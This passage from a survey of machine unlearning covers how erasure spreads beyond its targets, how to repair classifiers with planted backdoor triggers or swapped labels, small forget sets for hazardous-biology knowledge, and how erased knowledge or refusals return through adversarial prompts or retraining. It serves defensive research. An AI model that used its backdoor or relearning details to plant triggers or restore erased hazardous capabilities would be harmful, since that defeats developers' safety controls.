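An erasure method also extends its effect from given examples to others, but nobody sets a distance at which the effect should stop. Outputs that overlap more with the forget examples tend to shift more, but a language model's answer changes only when the shift is large enough to make another answer more likely. This implicit threshold varies from fact to fact. The model may lose a weakly learned fact about Columbia but still answer "73" to a paraphrase, even though the paraphrase is much closer to the forget set.

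The developer can train for fewer steps or give the retain loss more weight, but both changes affect many answers at once, and the developer has to test the model to find out which ones. When the target is rare, a low error rate can also damage more facts than the developer wanted to remove. Suppose a model knows 25 facts about the Challenger disaster and ten million others. An erasure that damages one in 100,000 of the others damages 100 facts outside the scope, four times as many as the developer wanted to remove.

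Content ID also records which reference file led to each claim. When YouTube removes a bad file, it releases every claim that depended on that file, and the videos are unchanged. A weight update has no comparable list of the answers each forget example affected. If the developer saved the original weights, restoring them brings back the facts about Columbia, but also those about Challenger. Training the model on Columbia again is another weight update, with its own side effects.

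An uploader learns that a claim exists and can dispute it, but someone who asks the model about Columbia and gets a wrong answer has no way to know that a request about Challenger caused it. A developer can therefore expect user complaints to reveal even less about over-removal than disputes do about Content ID.

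## Erasing a pattern when only part of the data has been found

A developer sometimes learns after training a model that some of the data was wrong. Annotators may have confused two labels, or an attacker may have planted altered pictures on websites that the developer copied. The developer can pay people to check only a sample of the data, so many bad examples remain unidentified. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named the task of repairing a model in this situation corrective unlearning.

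The discovery rate is the share of the bad examples that the developer has found. If S is the forget set and S^full contains all the bad examples, then

$$\text{discovery rate}=\frac{|S|}{|S^{\text{full}}|}$$

Goel and colleagues assume that people check a random sample of the training data, so the bad examples they find are also a random sample of all the bad ones. If they check 5,000 of 50,000 pictures and find 50 bad ones, the discovery rate is about 10%, and roughly 450 remain in the other 45,000. Most forget requests don't allow such an estimate, because the requester seldom picks examples at random. A tip-off about one suspicious website wouldn't allow one either.

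### Two ways to corrupt a classifier

Goel and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training photographs. For one test, they took 500 photographs, turned about three pixels white in the bottom right corner, and labelled them all as class 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. A model trained on these data learns a backdoor: it classifies ordinary pictures normally but labels nearly any picture with the white patch, called the trigger, as an airplane.

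The other test swapped labels between half of the cats and half of the dogs in CIFAR-10, which affected 5,000 pictures, and between half of the maples and half of the oaks in CIFAR-100, which affected 500. A model trained on either dataset often confuses the two swapped classes.

They then measured two kinds of accuracy on new pictures. Corrected accuracy is the share of right answers on pictures of the kind the corruption affects, such as those with the trigger, or those of cats and dogs. It is low if the method has removed too little. Retain accuracy is the share of right answers on all other pictures, and it falls if the method has removed too much.

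### Why retraining stops being the gold standard

When Goel and colleagues retrained the model without the bad pictures they had found, the backdoor survived even if they had found 80% of them. At lower discovery rates, retraining brought no improvement. At 80%, 100 pictures with the trigger remain among the 49,600 used for retraining, or about one in 500. In a separate test, planting only 100 such pictures from the start created a backdoor that was just as hard to remove. When the bad data consisted of swapped labels instead, retraining helped steadily more as the discovery rate rose.

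Retraining achieved example-level removal, since the new model never saw the pictures in the forget set. But the developer wanted to remove the backdoor, which is concept-level removal. The right reference for that is a model trained without any of the 500 pictures, which nobody can train without identifying the other 100. Methods that continue training the old model on the retain set have the same weakness, because the retain set contains the missed pictures.

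Goel and colleagues describe erasing partly discovered bad data as a different kind of problem from deleting specific records at a person's request. With a deletion request, the company knows which records to remove, and the obstacle is the computing power needed to retrain the model. When little of the bad data has been found, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the developer doesn't know which of the remaining data are bad.

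### Shrinking the weights that matter most

One method did remove the backdoor with only 10% of the bad pictures known. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) compares how strongly each weight affects the loss on the forget set with how strongly it affects the loss on the retain set. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, SSD shrinks the weight:

$$r_k=\frac{I_{\text{forget}}(k)}{I_{\text{retain}}(k)},\qquad \theta_k\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\theta_k}{c\,r_k}\quad\text{if } r_k>t$$

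Here θ_k is a weight, I is its estimated importance to each set, t is the threshold and c is a constant that controls how much the weight shrinks. SSD does no further training, so the model cannot relearn the backdoor from the 450 missed pictures. It took 1.8 minutes, while retraining took about 50.

The repair lowered retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.94 percentage points from 90.52%, averaged over all discovery rates. On CIFAR-100, retain accuracy fell by 3.25 points from 73.79%.

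SSD didn't reduce the confusion between swapped classes at all. To find out why, Goel and colleagues compared the ratios r_k for the trigger and the swapped labels. A few weights had ratios as high as 800 with the trigger, but none reached 200 with swapped labels. The link between the white patch and "airplane" probably depends mostly on a few weights, so SSD can shrink them. Confusing cats with dogs seems to involve many weights that also help the model recognize other things.

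SSD's success also depended on its settings, t and c. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each case, and only some removed the backdoor. A developer who picked the combination with the best accuracy on ordinary pictures might well have kept the backdoor, since it hardly affects those pictures. The researchers therefore chose a combination by giving equal weight to ordinary accuracy and to the share of forget-set pictures on which the model had changed its answer.

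### Using the found examples to find the rest

The developer could instead use the known bad examples to search for the missing ones, then retrain without any of them. Goel and colleagues say that the search's success depends mainly on how many bad examples the developer has, how many numbers describe each example, and how complicated the pattern is. They cite lower bounds from learning theory which suggest that the search may be impossible with few examples of a subtle pattern in complex data.

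A CIFAR picture is 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels, and the forget set in the trigger test has at most 500 pictures. A simple rule that gives each number its own weight can separate almost any 500 pictures from any other 500, even if the two groups differ only by chance. A rule that correctly identifies all the known bad pictures may therefore be no help in finding the missing ones.

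But this argument assumes the worst case, in which the searcher has no reason to prefer one rule to another. Someone who compares ten of the altered CIFAR pictures may well notice the white patch, and could then write a short program to find the others. Real attackers try to make the trigger hard to see. If they succeed, the developer again has to choose among many rules that all fit the examples, much as with the three Challenger pairs.

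### Regular patterns and random errors

Retraining failed on the trigger but helped with swapped labels, so the discovery rate alone can't predict how well a method will work. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) added a second factor, regularity, which is how much the bad examples have in common. Regularity is low for random wrong labels, medium for labels swapped between two classes, and high for a trigger that always leads to the same label.

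They recommend measuring regularity with a consistency score, which is how often models trained without a particular bad example still give it the same wrong label. Models nearly always do so for a picture with the trigger, because they have learned the label from the other pictures with the trigger, but hardly ever for a random wrong label, such as the cat labelled "chair".

Suppose 1,000 pictures are bad, and the developer finds 500 of them and retrains on everything else. If the bad pictures have the trigger, the remaining 500 all link the white patch to "airplane". The model learns that rule and applies it to any picture with the patch, including the 500 that the developer removed, so finding half of the bad pictures achieves almost nothing.

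If the wrong labels are random, no rule connects them, and the model can only memorize them one at a time. After retraining, it will still get many of the 500 missed pictures wrong, but it will probably classify most of the 500 pictures the developer found correctly, since they look like ordinary members of their classes. The share of the damage that retraining repairs is therefore about the same as the share of wrong labels the developer found.

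The existing methods each suited only some of these cases. Potion, a successor to SSD, removes triggers well but ruins the model when the errors are random, because it looks for a few responsible weights and there aren't any. Example-tied dropout, a way of training a model from scratch, removes random errors well but not triggers. It reserves some neurons for individual examples and switches them off after training. Random errors are stored mostly in those neurons, but a trigger is a shared pattern, so the model stores it in the neurons that stay on. A developer who doesn't know what kind of corruption the data contain can't safely choose either method.

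### How REM redirects the corruption

Schoepf and colleagues designed REM to work at any discovery rate and any level of regularity. It first adds new neurons with random weights to the trained model. It then applies NPO to the original part of the model, using only the forget set, until that part gives fewer than 20% of the forget examples their wrong labels. This step doesn't use the retain set, so the missed examples can't interfere, but the step makes other predictions worse.

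To repair a model, REM adds new neurons and trains the enlarged model on all the data, including the known bad examples with their wrong labels. Every example passes through the whole original part but only a fifth of the new neurons. All the known bad examples share the same fifth, while each other example uses its own randomly selected fifth. NPO keeps pushing the original part away from the known wrong labels, so the model can fit those labels most easily by storing them in the shared group of new neurons. Finally, REM deletes all the new neurons.

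REM can't send the missed examples through the shared group, since nobody knows which they are. But any random selection includes, on average, a fifth of the shared group, so the link the group has learned between patch and label is still partly available for a missed picture with the trigger. In a test with half of the trigger pictures known, the original part gave the attacker's label to 99.0% of all pictures with the trigger before REM. Afterward, this fell to about 10%, the chance level with ten classes.

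The main comparison used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad pictures, ten discovery rates from 10% to 100%, and all three levels of regularity. The results below are averages over all these settings for a network half the usual size. The combined score multiplies the two accuracies, so a method that ruins the model can't score well.

| Method | Accuracy on the bad pictures, by their true labels | Accuracy on new pictures | Combined score |
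|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 73.4 |
| NPO alone | 64.8% | 87.6% | 56.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 55.5 |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% | 48.5 |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 36.2 |
| No erasure | 35.3% | 89.9% | 31.7 |

The small network made the task easier because it had less room to memorize random errors. With a full-size network, REM scored 59.7, retraining 40.4 and the unrepaired model 13.8. REM also scored highest with a different type of network on photographs of house numbers, but its lead was smaller, with 73.3 against 67.1 for gradient ascent. Averages like these can also hide failures, as gradient ascent beats retraining in the table but does poorly on random errors.

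RELOAD, a newer method from *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), fits this account less well. It takes one gradient ascent step, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set to random values, and then trains the model on the retain set. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 poisoned images, it reached high corrected accuracy with only ten of them known. The last step used the other 90, which should have taught the model the backdoor again. Perhaps those images have less effect on a model that is already mostly trained than on one that starts from scratch.

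Newatia and colleagues also report that on poisoned CIFAR-100 data, RELOAD did worse than Bad Teacher, a method that trains the model to give random answers on the forget set. Bad Teacher had done poorly in Goel and colleagues' tests, so the ranking of methods evidently depends on details of the experiment as well as on the discovery rate and regularity.

### Forgetting from a handful of examples

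REM and RELOAD need access to the training data. Yoon and colleagues' 2022 method for few-shot unlearning instead reconstructs a substitute for the data from the model and a few samples. They tested it on handwritten digits in which every 7 with a bar through its stem had the label 2. There were hundreds of these crossed sevens, and the model classified all of them as 2s.

To build the substitute, they train a second network to generate digits that the model classifies confidently, some of them similar to the samples. They then measure how far each generated digit is from the samples in the model's internal representation, and count digits closer than a threshold as targets. The software sets this threshold where the sorted distances jump, so nobody has to choose it by hand. Finally, they train the model on the generated digits, with the targets either relabelled or left out.

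The instructions that came with the samples made a large difference. With 3% of the crossed sevens and the instruction that they were not 2s, the model recognized 99.7% of crossed sevens as 7s. When the only instruction was to remove the same samples, it recognized 5.6%. Even a model retrained from scratch without any of the mislabelled digits recognized only 74.5%, because nothing in its training showed what a crossed seven was.

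In another experiment, the labels were correct and the aim was to forget crossed sevens but keep ordinary ones. Using a single crossed seven as the forget example lowered accuracy on crossed sevens from 98.5% to 20.4%, while accuracy on all other digits stayed at 98.8%. Accuracy on crossed sevens fell well below that of a model retrained without them, which still recognized 74.5% because they look like ordinary sevens. The task was harder with colour photographs. Forgetting the trucks in CIFAR-10 using 3% of the truck pictures lowered accuracy on the other classes from 92.7% to between 86.4% and 89.7%.

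De Min and colleagues built a benchmark called 1-SHUI for forgetting people from one photograph each. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) uses the benchmark's data splits for two collections of faces, one of celebrities and one from family albums that show the same people at different ages. The benchmark specifies in advance that each photograph stands for a particular person, so the paper's method doesn't have to infer whether the request also covers that person's relatives or everyone with the same glasses. The method also trains on the retain set, which makes its tests easier than forgetting from a single photograph alone.

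### Recreating the corruption

A developer who knows what kind of corruption to expect may not need any of the original bad examples. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) make new ones, which they call a proxy set. For a backdoor, they add the trigger to other pictures and give those pictures the attacker's label. For random errors, they give pictures random wrong labels.

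They train the corrupted model a little further on the proxy set, which makes the corruption worse. The change in the weights shows roughly which direction makes the model more corrupted, so they move the original weights the opposite way:

$$\tau=\theta_{\text{proxy}}-\theta,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-a\,\tau$$

Here θ is the corrupted model's weights, θ_proxy is the weights after the extra training, and a sets the size of the correction. Adding and subtracting such weight changes is called task arithmetic. For a backdoor, the researchers choose the smallest a at which at most 1% of the proxy pictures still receive the attacker's label. Random errors have no single wrong label to check for, so the researchers instead choose a based on how often pictures with similar internal representations receive the same prediction, with a penalty if the model stops using some of the classes.

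In most tests the proxy set was 2% the size of the training data, or about 1,000 pictures for CIFAR-10. The method averaged 90.3 for a large pretrained network on a backdoor score that combines ordinary accuracy with resistance to the trigger. Potion averaged 54.5, and a model trained only on clean data averaged 94.5.

The method also reduced random errors, although the model had not seen the proxy set's wrong labels before the extra training. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, it raised the pretrained network's accuracy from 76.2% to 95.5%, compared with 98.5% for clean training. The extra training on new random labels seems to strengthen a general tendency to memorize errors, which the subtraction then weakens. The improvement depends heavily on pretraining. A network that started from random weights improved only from 60.0% to 65.8%, compared with 87.4% for clean training.

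On Clothing1M, a large collection of product pictures with real labelling errors, Mozafari and colleagues used 1,000 proxy pictures with random labels. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.3%. Training on the same number of correctly labelled pictures raised it to 71.6%, so a developer who can afford 1,000 correct labels may do better with ordinary training.

The developer has to describe the corruption well enough to reproduce it, because the approach doesn't infer the scope from examples. Describing it is easy when the trigger is known but impossible when nobody has noticed the trigger.

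### When the right answer is known

Nearly all of these experiments used image classifiers, where every picture has a correct label. After a successful correction, the model again labels a picture of a cat with a white patch as a cat. Erasing true knowledge, such as the length of Challenger's last flight, leaves no particular answer that the model should give, so corrected accuracy has no direct equivalent. Removing a corruption should also make the model better, whereas erasing true knowledge makes it worse at something, so a drop in accuracy after erasing knowledge could be either the intended result or damage.

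The number of possible answers also affects how well a method works. Goel and colleagues repeated the trigger test on medical images with two labels, tumour or no tumour. Scrub, a method that pushes the model away from its old answers on the forget set, had done poorly with the trigger on CIFAR but worked well here. When there are only two labels, moving away from the wrong one leads to the right one, whereas a language model that moves away from "73 seconds" has many other outputs to move to.

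The researchers also planted most of the corruption themselves, so they knew exactly which pictures it covered and could measure the discovery rate. Their measures of over-removal were less exact. Retain accuracy is an average over thousands of ordinary pictures, so it would hardly change if the model could no longer recognize the few with something white in the bottom right corner.

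## How far forgetting spreads in current models

In language models, as in image classifiers, forgetting spreads much further in some cases than in others. Training a model to forget thirty articles can be enough to make it fail a whole exam on dangerous biology, yet a model trained to forget a single sentence may still give the same answer in other words.

### Erasing with a twentieth of the forget set

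The WMDP benchmark tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and its usual forget sets for biology and computer security have 600 articles each. Pal and colleagues repeated the erasure on Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, using random selections of 60, 30 and 6 articles. "Coreset" is their term for a small selection that works as well as the full set.

The table shows the model's accuracy on WMDP questions, where guessing would score 25%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Before erasure, the model scored 58.5% on MMLU. The 5% figures are averages over five random selections.

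| Subject and method | WMDP before | WMDP, full set | WMDP, random 5% | MMLU, full set | MMLU, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.7% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| Biology, NPO | 64.7% | 25.9% | 27.5% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| Computer security, RMU | 44.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Computer security, NPO | 44.5% | 31.8% | 32.8% | 56.8% | 57.2% |

Thirty articles did about as well as 600. The researchers tried choosing the articles with the largest effect on the weights, the most typical ones, or the ones the model seemed to have memorized best, but the gains were mostly no larger than the differences between random selections.

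Smaller sets needed more repetition. The standard RMU procedure goes through the 600 articles once. The researchers went through 30 articles 20 times, and with six articles they needed more than 70 passes to get a similar score. The 30-article run involved 600 readings, as many as the standard procedure, but of less varied text.

Pal and colleagues found much the same on MUSE, a benchmark for erasing copyrighted text, part of which uses the Harry Potter books. RMU with the full forget set lowered a score for reciting the books word for word from 99.6 to 5.4, and RMU with a random 5% of the set lowered it to 4.0. A score for answering questions about the books fell from 58.3 to 18.7 with the full set and to 19.4 with 5%. A model trained without the books scored 28.9 on those questions, so both erasures removed too much by the retraining standard. A score for knowledge the model should have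 kept also fell, from 67.0 to 40.3 with the full set but only to 54.6 with 5%.

The other part of MUSE uses BBC news articles, and its results were less stable. With RMU and 5% of the articles, the score for answering questions about the news averaged 13.0, but the standard deviation over the random selections was 17.2, so the score evidently depended heavily on which articles were chosen. With all the articles, the score fell only from 62.9 to 54.7.

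On WMDP, unlearning with a small forget set seems to have left the model in nearly the same state as unlearning with the full set. Mixtures of the two models' weights, in various proportions, did about as badly on the exam as the originals. Adversarial prompts designed to recover the biology knowledge raised accuracy by 21.8 percentage points after RMU with the full set and by 20.7 after RMU with 5% of it.

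The two kinds of model responded differently to further training, however. When Pal and colleagues trained models erased with NPO on up to 600 examples of unrelated maths problems or news, some of the hazardous knowledge returned. In some cases, such as when biology was erased and the new training was on maths, the models erased with small sets recovered the knowledge faster and more fully. The researchers suggest that new training can undo the erasure when it uses more examples than the forget set did. A developer who uses only 30 articles to save effort may therefore get the same exam score but a less durable erasure.

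### What the thirty articles have in common

Pal and colleagues think a fairly small number of technical words causes most of the forgetting. They had another language model pick out every word in the forget articles related to chemistry, biology or disease, then deleted all the other words and ran the erasure on what remained. After 300 passes, the keywords alone had produced most of the drop in accuracy that the full text produces. A random 5% of the articles contains about 14% of the full set's keywords, presumably because many of the words appear in several articles.

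This erasure seems to have removed the model's ability to handle text containing words such as "measles", "rabies" and "anthrax". It can't have worked by removing facts one by one, because a string of such words doesn't state any fact. The researchers gave the models, after erasure, the openings of two passages, one about the bacteria that cause urinary infections and one about viruses that carry vaccines into the body. The models continued with strings of symbols or repeated "were" and "and". Both passages came from the forget set, although neither subject is obviously dangerous and the researchers who built WMDP wanted to preserve general biology.

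The WMDP scores are therefore weaker evidence of well-aimed forgetting than they appear. A model that breaks down at technical terms will score badly on WMDP whichever 30 articles the developer chose. MMLU might not reveal the problem, because most of its subjects have nothing to do with biology. Pal and colleagues also suspect that the articles in each benchmark's forget set overlap so much that a few can stand in for the rest, and that the coreset effect would be much weaker if the articles were independent.

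Requests to forget an entity, such as a person, seem to lack this redundancy. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) tested forget sets that covered different shares of the knowledge about an entity. Forgetting weakened as coverage fell, while knowledge about neighbouring entities hardly changed. The paper notes that Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, also identified poor coverage as a main obstacle. The contrast with WMDP makes sense because articles on virology share a vocabulary, whereas a person's birthplace and employer may have nothing in common except the person. In the terms of the classifier experiments, dangerous biology is a regular target, while a biography is closer to a list of separate facts.

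Forgetting can also spread from one kind of harm to another. In 2024, Zhexin Zhang and colleagues reported in *Safe Unlearning* that erasing a model's answers to some harmful questions also suppressed its answers to others. A developer who wants the model to stop assisting with crime in general would welcome this, but it doesn't prove that the model lost its knowledge of every crime involved. All of these answers involve the model agreeing to help, whatever the subject. If the erasure mainly weakened that tendency, the model could still have the knowledge.

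### The same answer in other words

Erasure often spreads much less when the target is a single fact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors. The model's original answer was that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the probability of that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model now output "She mainly writes in English."

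The probabilities of all possible answers to a question must add up to 1, so lowering one answer raises others. A simplified calculation shows which ones gain most. Suppose the model gives each complete answer v a score z_v and converts the scores into probabilities π_v with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total. If the answers have nothing else in common, one step of gradient ascent against a target answer changes the scores by

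$$\Delta z_{\text{target}}=-\eta\,(1-\pi_{\text{target}}),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,\pi_v\ \text{ for every other answer } v$$

where η is the step size. The target's score falls, and the other scores rise in proportion to how probable those answers already are.

Suppose a model is asked when Challenger broke up and gives a probability of 0.6 to "after 73 seconds", 0.3 to "just over a minute into the flight" and 0.1 to "after two minutes". One step with η = 1 lowers the first probability to 0.44 and raises the second to 0.44, but raises the third only to 0.12. Most of the lost probability goes to the second answer, a paraphrase of the first, because it was the next most likely. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect.

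To test whether unlearning an answer makes its paraphrases more likely in practice, researchers generated many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. Another language model rated the most probable fifth as closest in meaning to the target. At first, both gradient ascent and NPO made these answers more likely. Gradient ascent later ruined them along with the rest of the model's output, and in one example the model could only repeat the word "always". With NPO, the paraphrases stayed likely throughout. The unlearned model's answers were also much closer in meaning to the original answers than those of a model retrained without the forget set.

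The simplified calculation ignores the weights that different answers share. Li and colleagues use a fuller formula from earlier research, in which one training step on a forget answer y_f changes the log-probability of another answer y to the same question by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y)\;\approx\;-\eta\;A(y)\;K(y,y_f)\;G(y_f)$$

G is the direct push from the forget loss. K measures how strongly a change made for y_f carries over to y, much like the overlap k_af in linear regression. A adjusts for the constraint that probabilities add up to 1. If a paraphrase depends on many of the same weights as the target, the erasure can lower the probability of both. If it doesn't, the paraphrase gains the probability that the target loses. A developer can't predict which will happen from the forget set alone, because K depends on the model.

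As a remedy, Li and colleagues also train the model to forget its own most confident answers. On TOFU, with a small Llama model and 5% of the fictitious authors to forget, this raised a combined score for forgetting and general usefulness from 0.54 with NPO to 0.58, compared with 0.64 for retraining.

Even if a model no longer states a fact in any wording, it may be able to work it out from what remains, as it could work out how long Challenger flew from the times of liftoff and breakup. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) compared scoring erasure on the erased fact alone with a score that also counts related facts from which the model could infer it. The second score was at least 20% lower in most cases, and over 30% lower in more than half of the settings. Models that kept more than 80% of the facts surrounding the target also kept most of the facts that support the inference. A developer therefore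 can't always preserve all the surrounding facts and still make the model forget the target completely, because some of them help the model infer it.

NPO reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to near chance, but on TOFU it left answers to paraphrased questions intact. The choice of method therefore can't by itself explain why forgetting spreads widely in one case and narrowly in the other. The tests also differ, and WMDP's multiple-choice questions don't show what the model would say in its own words.

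### Damage to questions of the same form

Forgetting can also spread in directions nobody intended. Developers usually expect it to damage what the model knows about related subjects. If a model must forget J. K. Rowling, they check what it knows about other writers, such as Mark Twain, or about people connected with her, such as the actress Emma Watson. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, added questions that share only their form with those in the forget set. If the forget set includes "When was J. K. Rowling born?", one of these might be "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

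They found such questions with a measure of how similar two sentences look:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is a sentence's length in characters. Chang and Lee first replace names with placeholders. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" score 0.88, although one is about a date and the other about a place. "In what year was X born?" means nearly the same as "When was X born?", but the two score only about 0.6.

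The researchers tested gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training and a method that teaches the model to prefer a refusal to its old answer. They adjusted all four to reach a similar level of forgetting, and used them on ten famous people and on TOFU authors. Performance fell further on questions with the same form as the forget questions than on questions about related subjects. In the tests with famous people, it made little difference whether the related questions concerned the same profession or a close associate. Performance fell most on questions that were both related and similar in form. Although the forget set contained only people, most methods harmed performance more on same-form questions about companies, products and creative works than on those about other people.

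Form may not be the whole explanation, since "When was Nelson Mandela born?" and the forget question also both ask for a date of birth. When Chang and Lee reworded the test questions, the model still lost more on the same-form group than on the others. The erasure may therefore have damaged something the model uses to recall birth dates, however the question is phrased.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found stronger evidence that wording matters by studying what brings forgotten answers back. They erased ten TOFU authors from a model and then trained it further on one of two harmless sets. One contained other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces, and the other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the erased questions about names. They then tested whether the model would again produce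 the erased authors' full names.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent erased authors' names, further training on other facts about the same authors restored none of the names, even after many steps. Training on different authors' names restored the erased names after only a few steps. With NPO and a third method, recovery also depended more on the form of the training facts than on whom they were about.

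Results on an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that forgotten material returns more readily when the model is later trained on the same topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR compared datasets of different sizes, so some models trained for more steps than others. When they used the same number of steps for every dataset, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even training on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much forgotten material as training on descriptions of Harry Potter.

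They trace the effect to how the answers are written. A typical TOFU answer begins with a phrase like "The full name of the author is" and ends with the name. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every word in the answer, but the opening phrase occurs in many forget examples, and each one lowers its probability further. The model therefore loses the phrase more thoroughly than the name. Answers about other authors use the same phrase, so they get worse too. When later training restores the phrase, the erased names can come back with it.

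Rewording the forget questions in many ways before the erasure largely prevented the names from returning. The reworded questions still asked for full names, so the kind of fact can't explain the whole effect either. A combined score on authors the model was meant to remember also rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

These findings suggest that the Challenger request could damage a model's answer about when lightning struck Apollo 12 more than its answer about who flew on Challenger's first mission. The lightning struck about 36 seconds after liftoff. A question about how many seconds into the flight that happened has little to do with the Challenger disaster, but it has almost the same form as the question about the 73 seconds.

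In 2025, Ibtihel Amara and colleagues found that erasing one concept from an image generator also degraded its pictures of other concepts. A generator probably uses many of the same internal features, such as fur and four legs, to draw dogs and foxes, so removing dogs could easily make its pictures of foxes worse. A developer who only checked that the generator no longer drew dogs would miss the damage to foxes.

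### The order of training

The spread also depends on the order in which a model learned its training data, which cannot be determined from the forget set or the erasure method. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained six copies of a Llama model with three billion weights on the same data in different orders. The data consisted of 40 unsafe requests, each with a refusal and two replies that agreed to help. One helpful reply began "You can try the following steps" and the other "To make", followed by the harmful item. Each copy learned all the replies of one kind before the next, and the six copies covered every possible order.

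The researchers then used gradient ascent to erase the replies that began "You can try the following steps". In two copies, both of which had learned the erased wording first, the other helpful replies also became less likely than a refusal. In the remaining four, only the erased wording became less likely. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but the experiment shows that the same examples and method can produce shallow forgetting in one model and deeper forgetting in another.

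Yu and colleagues found related differences in five larger experiments, with Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about the TOFU authors, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They tried the refusal stage in each of the four positions and then erased the refusals. Forgetting was nearly always slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. In the Llama model with eight billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal and 20 rewordings of it by 14.9 when the refusal stage came first, but by only 2.9 when it came last. Erasing the refusals also affected accuracy in mathematics, and in some models this effect varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order of training.

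For linear regression, they prove that such differences grow during erasure. Suppose two models learned the same data in opposite orders, and let Δ₀ be the difference between their weights. After t steps of gradient ascent on k forget examples, the difference is

$$\Delta_t=\left(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U\right)^{t}\Delta_0$$

where X_U contains the inputs of the forget examples, I is the identity matrix and η is the step size. Differences along features that the forget examples use grow by a constant factor at each step, and all others stay the same. If the factor is 1.05, a difference becomes about 130 times as large after 100 steps. The two models' predictions eventually move so far apart that they can't both match the same retrained model.

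The "impossibility" in the title depends on using the same retrained model as the reference for both models. Triantafillou and colleagues define the reference in terms of the training procedure, which could include the order of the data, so each model would then have its own reference. That would answer the formal objection, but it wouldn't help a developer who doesn't know the order or whose method ignores it. The proof also covers only gradient ascent without a retain set, and adding one might limit the divergence.

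Ma and colleagues found that entities a model had learned through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after the main one, were easier to erase than entities from the main training. This is consistent with the slow forgetting of recently learned refusals, because Yu and colleagues compared only different stages of fine-tuning. But it limits what TOFU can show. Models learn about the fictional authors in TOFU only through fine-tuning, whereas a language model will have been trained on many documents about the Challenger disaster during its main training. The paraphrases that survived on TOFU may be even harder to remove when the fact is real.

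The forget examples and the method, then, do not fully determine how far forgetting spreads. Suppose a developer finds settings that make one model forget the Challenger disaster, however the question is worded, and still remember Columbia. If the company then trains a new version on the same data in a different order, the same examples and settings may leave it able to answer reworded questions about Challenger, or may damage its knowledge of Columbia. The developer will have to test the new model to find out.

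## Choosing forget and retain data to mark the limit

A developer can choose the examples used for erasure, though not the order in which the model learned its training data. In most experiments, a benchmark supplies these examples. A real request may include only the title of a song that the model should stop reciting, so somebody has to build a forget set from it.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, call choosing the forget data "forget set curation". Their benchmark for it, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg, an online library of largely out-of-copyright books. A typical request names 50 works that the model should stop reproducing word for word. The model should still be able to quote all the other works and know what the 50 contain. The benchmark tests knowledge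 of the works' content with 12,088 questions, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

### When a model can recite a passage

The researchers slide a window of 200 characters along each work, ten characters at a time. They give the model the first 100 characters, x, and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100, z:

$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{|z|}p_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})$$

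Here z_t is the t-th word or piece of a word in the continuation, z_{<t} is the part of the continuation before it, and θ is the model's weights. A passage is extractable if p_z is at least 0.001, meaning the model would produce it at least about once in a thousand attempts. To reach that threshold for a 25-piece continuation, the model has to give each piece a probability of about 76% on average.

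### Where a song's words turn up

The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" are on many lyrics sites, but Jha and colleagues also found them in a Python program on GitHub, in a newspaper report about a flash mob and in a programmer's answer that used them as filler text. A food critic had used the chorus to describe a sandwich. In one training corpus, exact matches of at least 25 consecutive words covered 56.4% of the song and came from at least 147 documents.

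A song may include older text. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so matches of seven words or more cover about 20% of the song in a corpus that predates its release. His song "Drive" came out in 2025, yet two models trained earlier gave high probabilities to parts of its chorus. The chorus is so repetitive that the first 100 characters are almost enough to predict the next 100. No training documents are responsible for those probabilities, so a search could not find any.

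If a developer puts only the official lyrics in the forget set, it leaves out most of these sources. Adding every document with a matching line also trains the model to forget unrelated text, such as prose about sandwiches.

### What keyword search erased

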